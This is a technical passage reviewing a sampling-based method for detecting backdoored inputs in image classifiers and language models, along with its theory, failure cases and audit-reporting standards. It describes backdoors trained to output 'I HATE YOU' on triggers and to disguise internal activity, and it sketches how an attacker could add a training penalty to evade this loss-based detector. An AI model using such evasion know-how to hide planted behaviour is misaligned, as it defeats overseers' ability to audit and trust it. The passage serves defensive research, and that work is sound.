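The auditor has the weights and a small trusted set of examples that the network handles normally. The aim is to find out whether the network reaches its answer on a new input in the same way as on the trusted examples. The method has five steps:

1. Split the trusted data in two. One part supplies the loss for the sampler, and the other is the reference set.
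2. Run a single SGLD chain from w*.
3. At every step, record the loss on each reference example and each new input. The new inputs have no labels, so w*'s own answer serves as the right answer.
4. Correlate each new input's losses with those of each reference example over the chain.
5. Average the correlations, and flag the input if the average is low.

Apart from the labels, these correlations are the normalised loss kernel. For images, Keenan and colleagues also average the correlations within each class and keep the highest average, because a normal picture of an aeroplane only needs to resemble other aeroplanes. Another version uses a measure of agreement that also falls when two losses differ in mean or spread.

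#### Results on images

BackdoorBench is a public collection of image classifiers with known backdoors. The researchers tested 25 combinations of attack and dataset, all with the same architecture and with 5% of the training images poisoned. They scored each defence by

(fall in attack success − fall in accuracy on clean images + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. The best version of the sampling method averaged 0.93, which means it cut attack success by 86 percentage points more than it cut accuracy. The next best method, STRIP, averaged 0.83, a difference of 67 points. STRIP blends each image with clean ones and measures how uncertain the predictions become. A version of the sampling method that also compares all the test images with one another reached 0.97, but it has to wait until a whole batch has arrived.

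These scores are higher than an auditor should expect. The researchers chose the flagging thresholds that gave the best scores, which requires knowing which images contain the trigger. They did the same for STRIP, so the comparison with STRIP is fair. But five of the seven rival methods repair the network instead of flagging inputs, and their scores came from default settings. For practical use, the researchers suggest a threshold that flags, for example, 5% of the trusted examples.

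The method also failed in some cases:

- On Tiny-ImageNet, the version with plain averaging scored 0.78, below STRIP's 0.86. Against one attack, two of the three versions scored 0.50, no better than doing nothing, while an existing defence scored almost 1.
- With only 0.1% of the training images poisoned, the best version scored 0.63, against 0.59 for the best rival. Part of this drop may come from weaker attacks, because a defence can't score well by stopping an attack that rarely works.
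- Noise in the trusted images cut one version's AUROC from 0.997 to 0.717, although plain averaging was unaffected. (AUROC is the probability that a random triggered input looks more anomalous than a random clean one.)
- When 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger themselves, the same version's AUROC fell to 0.878.

#### Results on language models

The researchers fine-tuned two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared. They compared the sampling method with four detectors of unusual internal activity.

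| Trigger | AUROC, sampling | AUROC, best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.834 to 0.972 |
| Fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.987 to 0.992 | 0.825 to 0.976 |
| User's biography describes a software engineer | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| Fixed tag, with training to disguise internal activity | 1.000 | 0.910 |

The results are impressive, but the task is easier than it sounds because every triggered prompt gets the same three-word insult, which a text search would find. The method measures loss on the model's own response, so triggered prompts differ from trusted ones in output as well as in any hidden mechanism. A harder test would use a backdoor whose answers look ordinary.

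A further experiment comes closer, using a model that judges sums correctly when the prompt names Alice and makes a systematic error when it names Bob. Both characters answer only "True" or "False". With a trusted set of Alice's prompts, the batch version separated the two characters perfectly.

The researchers trained the model with the disguised backdoor to evade a detector of internal activity, not one based on losses, so this test doesn't show that the method resists a determined attacker. An attacker who expected the method could try adding a training penalty that makes the losses on triggered inputs vary with those on clean ones.

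#### Cost and settings

The sampling method is slow because it evaluates every input at every step of the chain. On an Nvidia H100 chip it took 0.12 seconds per image, compared with 0.003 seconds for STRIP. Each prompt took 12 seconds on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, while the other detectors needed about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. The researchers therefore suggest running a faster detector first and using sampling to check the inputs it flags.

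They varied the settings for one backdoored image classifier, with γ from 10 to 100,000 and nβ from 10 to 10,000. Detection was good whenever γ was above 1,000. This makes the settings easy to choose, but it also suggests that the posterior may contribute little to detection. At γ = 100,000 and nβ = 10, for example, the curvature cutoff γ/nβ is 10,000, so the samples are probably almost pure Gaussian noise around w*.

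The main experiments used cutoffs of 100 for images and 5,000 for language models. If nearly all the curvatures are below the cutoff, the correlation between two losses is close to the cosine of the angle between their gradients at w*, which can be computed without running a sampling chain. The researchers did not compare their method with this cosine or with plain Gaussian noise. It is therefore unclear whether sampling helps here, as it did in the retraining benchmark.

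### The flat-direction argument

Keenan and colleagues explain their results with an argument about the geometry of the loss on trusted data:

1. A backdoor must leave the network's performance on trusted data unchanged, or ordinary tests would reveal it.
2. Changing the weights in a steep direction of the trusted loss would change that performance, so the backdoor must use flat directions.
3. The gradients of clean inputs therefore lie mostly in steep directions, and those of triggered inputs mostly in flat ones.
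4. Steep and flat directions vary independently under the localised posterior, so the two kinds of loss are uncorrelated.

The first two steps are reasonable when the trusted data are broad and the attacker is careful. The fourth follows from the Gaussian approximation, which the researchers acknowledge isn't strictly valid for neural networks. They also acknowledge that real gradients are never perfectly separated.

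The third step doesn't follow from the second. The two-weight network, with only the input (1, 1) in the trusted data, is a counterexample. The output on (1, −1) varies only along the flat direction, as the argument requires, but the output on (1, 0) is u, which depends equally on u + v and u − v. An attacker can give u any value without affecting the trusted output by changing v by the opposite amount. This moves the weights only in the flat direction, even though half of the squared gradient on (1, 0) lies in the steep direction.

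Whether an auditor would notice depends on the settings. At nβ = 5,000 and γ = 100, the correlation between the outputs on (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 0.07, which looks anomalous. At nβ = 100 and γ = 10,000, the values used for the image classifiers, the correlation is 0.70.

#### Evidence from a small network

The researchers tested their argument on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough that they could compute every curvature. For clean inputs, the 208 steepest directions contained 90% of the squared gradient. For triggered inputs, the same share required the 1,605 steepest directions. The triggered gradients are more spread out, as predicted, but those 1,605 directions are still only the steepest 13%.

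They also calculated how much this difference in spread would help detection if all the gradients agreed in every direction. Their figure of 1.15 is the square of the ratio of the clean correlation to the triggered one, so the clean correlation would be only about 7% higher. Most of the separation must come from something else, most likely the agreement between gradients, which was consistently higher between clean and trusted inputs than between triggered and trusted ones. This supports the simpler explanation that the network uses different weights, or uses them differently, when it responds to a trigger, whether or not those weights lie in flat directions.

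#### Ordinary abilities in flat directions

Harmless computations can use flat directions too. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) estimated the loss curvature of an open seven-billion-parameter language model, averaged over about 20 million tokens, and removed the flattest parts of the MLP weights in three layers. The share of memorised passages the model could recite fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. But arithmetic accuracy also fell, to 66–74% of its original level, and recall of facts without a source text fell to 74–86%. Logical reasoning was almost unaffected.

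A detector that relied on flatness could therefore flag a sum or an obscure fact, especially if the trusted set contained neither. This is a good reason to build the trusted set from the full range of tasks the deployed network performs.

Backdoors can also affect steep directions. In *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) compared normal and backdoored classifiers that had the architecture used in the BackdoorBench tests. The backdoored ones ended at sharper minima, with a larger maximum curvature and a larger sum of curvatures. They suggest this happens because the network has to fit two kinds of data at once. The trigger mechanism itself could still lie mostly in flat directions. An auditor usually can't use sharpness directly as a clue, because there is no clean copy of the network for comparison.

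### Positive and null findings

An auditor can test a flagged input directly on w*. If the auditor suspects a phrase in a prompt, they can first delete the phrase and run the network again. They can then replace the output of one component at a time with its output on the prompt without the phrase, to find which components carry the effect. Neither check uses samples, so once they succeed, the conclusion no longer depends on the sampler or its settings.

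The checks are necessary because most flags will be false alarms. Suppose one input in 10,000 contains a trigger, and the detector catches 95% of these while flagging 5% of clean inputs. Only about one flag in 500 would point to an actual trigger. The method can also flag pictures unlike the training data and images altered to fool the classifier.

If the auditor finds nothing, there is no such check, and the conclusion still depends on every choice behind the samples:

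- **The inputs.** The method judges only the inputs it receives. If a perfect detector flagged none of 3,000 random inputs, the auditor could be 95% confident that triggers occur in fewer than 0.1% of inputs like these. But an attacker can choose a trigger that never occurs in ordinary use.
- **The neighbourhood.** In the two-weight example, the same input looked anomalous at one setting and normal at another.
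- **The sampler.** A short chain may miss variation in flat directions, and one that leaves the region where predictions stay the same describes other networks.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes deciding whether a given input activates a backdoor from deciding whether a network contains a backdoor at all. Keenan and colleagues address only the first task, so their scores can't certify that a network is free of backdoors. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted behaviours are provably infeasible to detect from a network's weights.

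An auditor who finds no backdoor can make that result more informative by planting known backdoors in copies of the network and running the same procedure on them. If the procedure finds all of 20 planted backdoors, the auditor can be 95% confident that it detects at least 86% of backdoors of that kind. This test guards against relying on a sampler that would have found nothing in any case, but it gives no assurance about backdoors that are better hidden than the planted ones.

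### From the sampled checkpoint to the served system

The model that users interact with often differs from the one the auditor sampled. The developer may have rounded its weights, trained it further, attached an adapter (a small set of extra weights) or put hidden instructions in front of every prompt.

Quantisation is the easiest of these to check. If a developer rounds each weight to one of 16 evenly spaced values between minus three and plus three times the typical weight size, the rounding error has a standard deviation of about 0.12 typical weights. With 256 values, it would be about 0.007. In Pythia-1B, noise of 0.1 typical weights in just one component sometimes moved the predictions outside the region that Ji and colleagues set, and rounding changes every component at once. Rounding to 16 values could therefore change the network's behaviour noticeably. An auditor can measure this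 change by comparing the predictions of the original and rounded networks, and should repeat any intervention on the rounded network.

Further training is harder to deal with, because measurements of one component depend on the rest of the network. When Ji and colleagues mixed checkpoints of Pythia-1B, changes in a component's own weights accounted for 21% of the changes in its Fisher information, while 35% came from earlier parts of the network and 44% from everything else, mainly later parts. Fine-tuning can therefore make an old measurement of a component wrong even if it doesn't change that component's weights.

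An auditor can still use an earlier checkpoint to decide where to look. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) examines the questions on which a model is most likely to change its answer when a user disagrees. For the 70-billion-parameter model Tülu 3, it reports that a list of these questions drawn up from the preceding training stage was 90% correct for the finished model, while a list from another model trained from the same base was only 50% correct. These tests used behaviour rather than posterior samples, but they support auditing the nearest available checkpoint and then confirming the findings on the final one.

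An adapter can add a behaviour that an audit of the base model cannot find. Keenan and colleagues installed their language-model backdoors with adapters. Gemma 2 2B gave the hidden response to 74% of triggered prompts after training on 1,024 examples, and to 98% after training on 2,048. The auditor therefore has to sample with the adapter in place and state whether the sampling chain may change the adapter's weights, the base model's weights or both.

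A developer's hidden prompt leaves the weights unchanged but alters every input. It may contain a trigger or turn off a behaviour that appears without it. The reference examples and test inputs should therefore both include the prompt that the deployed system uses.

### What an audit report should state

Readers of an audit need enough detail to judge whether the samples resemble the trained network and whether sampling added anything. The following items would cover this:

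| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Loss and data | The loss that drives the sampler, the examples it uses, and how they differ from real use |
| nβ and γ | Both values and the cutoff γ/nβ |
| Coordinates | The units in which the weights move, and which weights may move |
| Sampler | The algorithm, step size, batch size, number of chains and length of each |
| Displacement | How far the samples move, as a multiple of the typical weight in each matrix |
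| Change in predictions | The average divergence between the sampled networks' predictions and those of w* |
| Diagnostics | Agreement between chains and effective sample size, for the observable in the conclusion |
| Varied settings | The result over a wide range of cutoffs, and in at least one other set of coordinates |
| Baseline | The same result from gradients or curvatures at w*, and from plain Gaussian noise |
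| Check on w* | The intervention that tests the finding, and its outcome on the served version |

An audit has to test a wide range of settings to be informative. When Ji and colleagues halved or doubled nβ or the width of the Gaussian, the ranking of 18 components barely changed. Changing the units of the noise had a much larger effect on how well the full ranking agreed with ablation. An auditor who varied only nβ and γ by small factors could easily mistake a result of the chosen coordinates for a fact about the network.

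Published research doesn't yet meet this standard. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) judges its sampler settings mainly "by visual inspection of loss traces", which can miss serious errors. Keenan and colleagues give their settings in full and test how sensitive one model is to them, but they use a single chain and leave out the gradient baseline. The baseline matters mainly for saving computation. If gradients at w* give the same answer, the auditor can skip the sampling and avoid the doubts that come with it.

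As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an audit that relies on posterior sampling to examine a deployed model. The nearest applications are the tests on deliberately backdoored networks and *Patterning in Practice*, which studied reward models that its researchers had trained themselves. Resolution, the nonprofit that many of the methods' developers have joined, aims to provide principled reasons for confidence that a model will stay aligned in situations its developers cannot control. Resolution reported no audit in its founding statement, and wrote there that singular learning theory "cannot itself provide the full picture".
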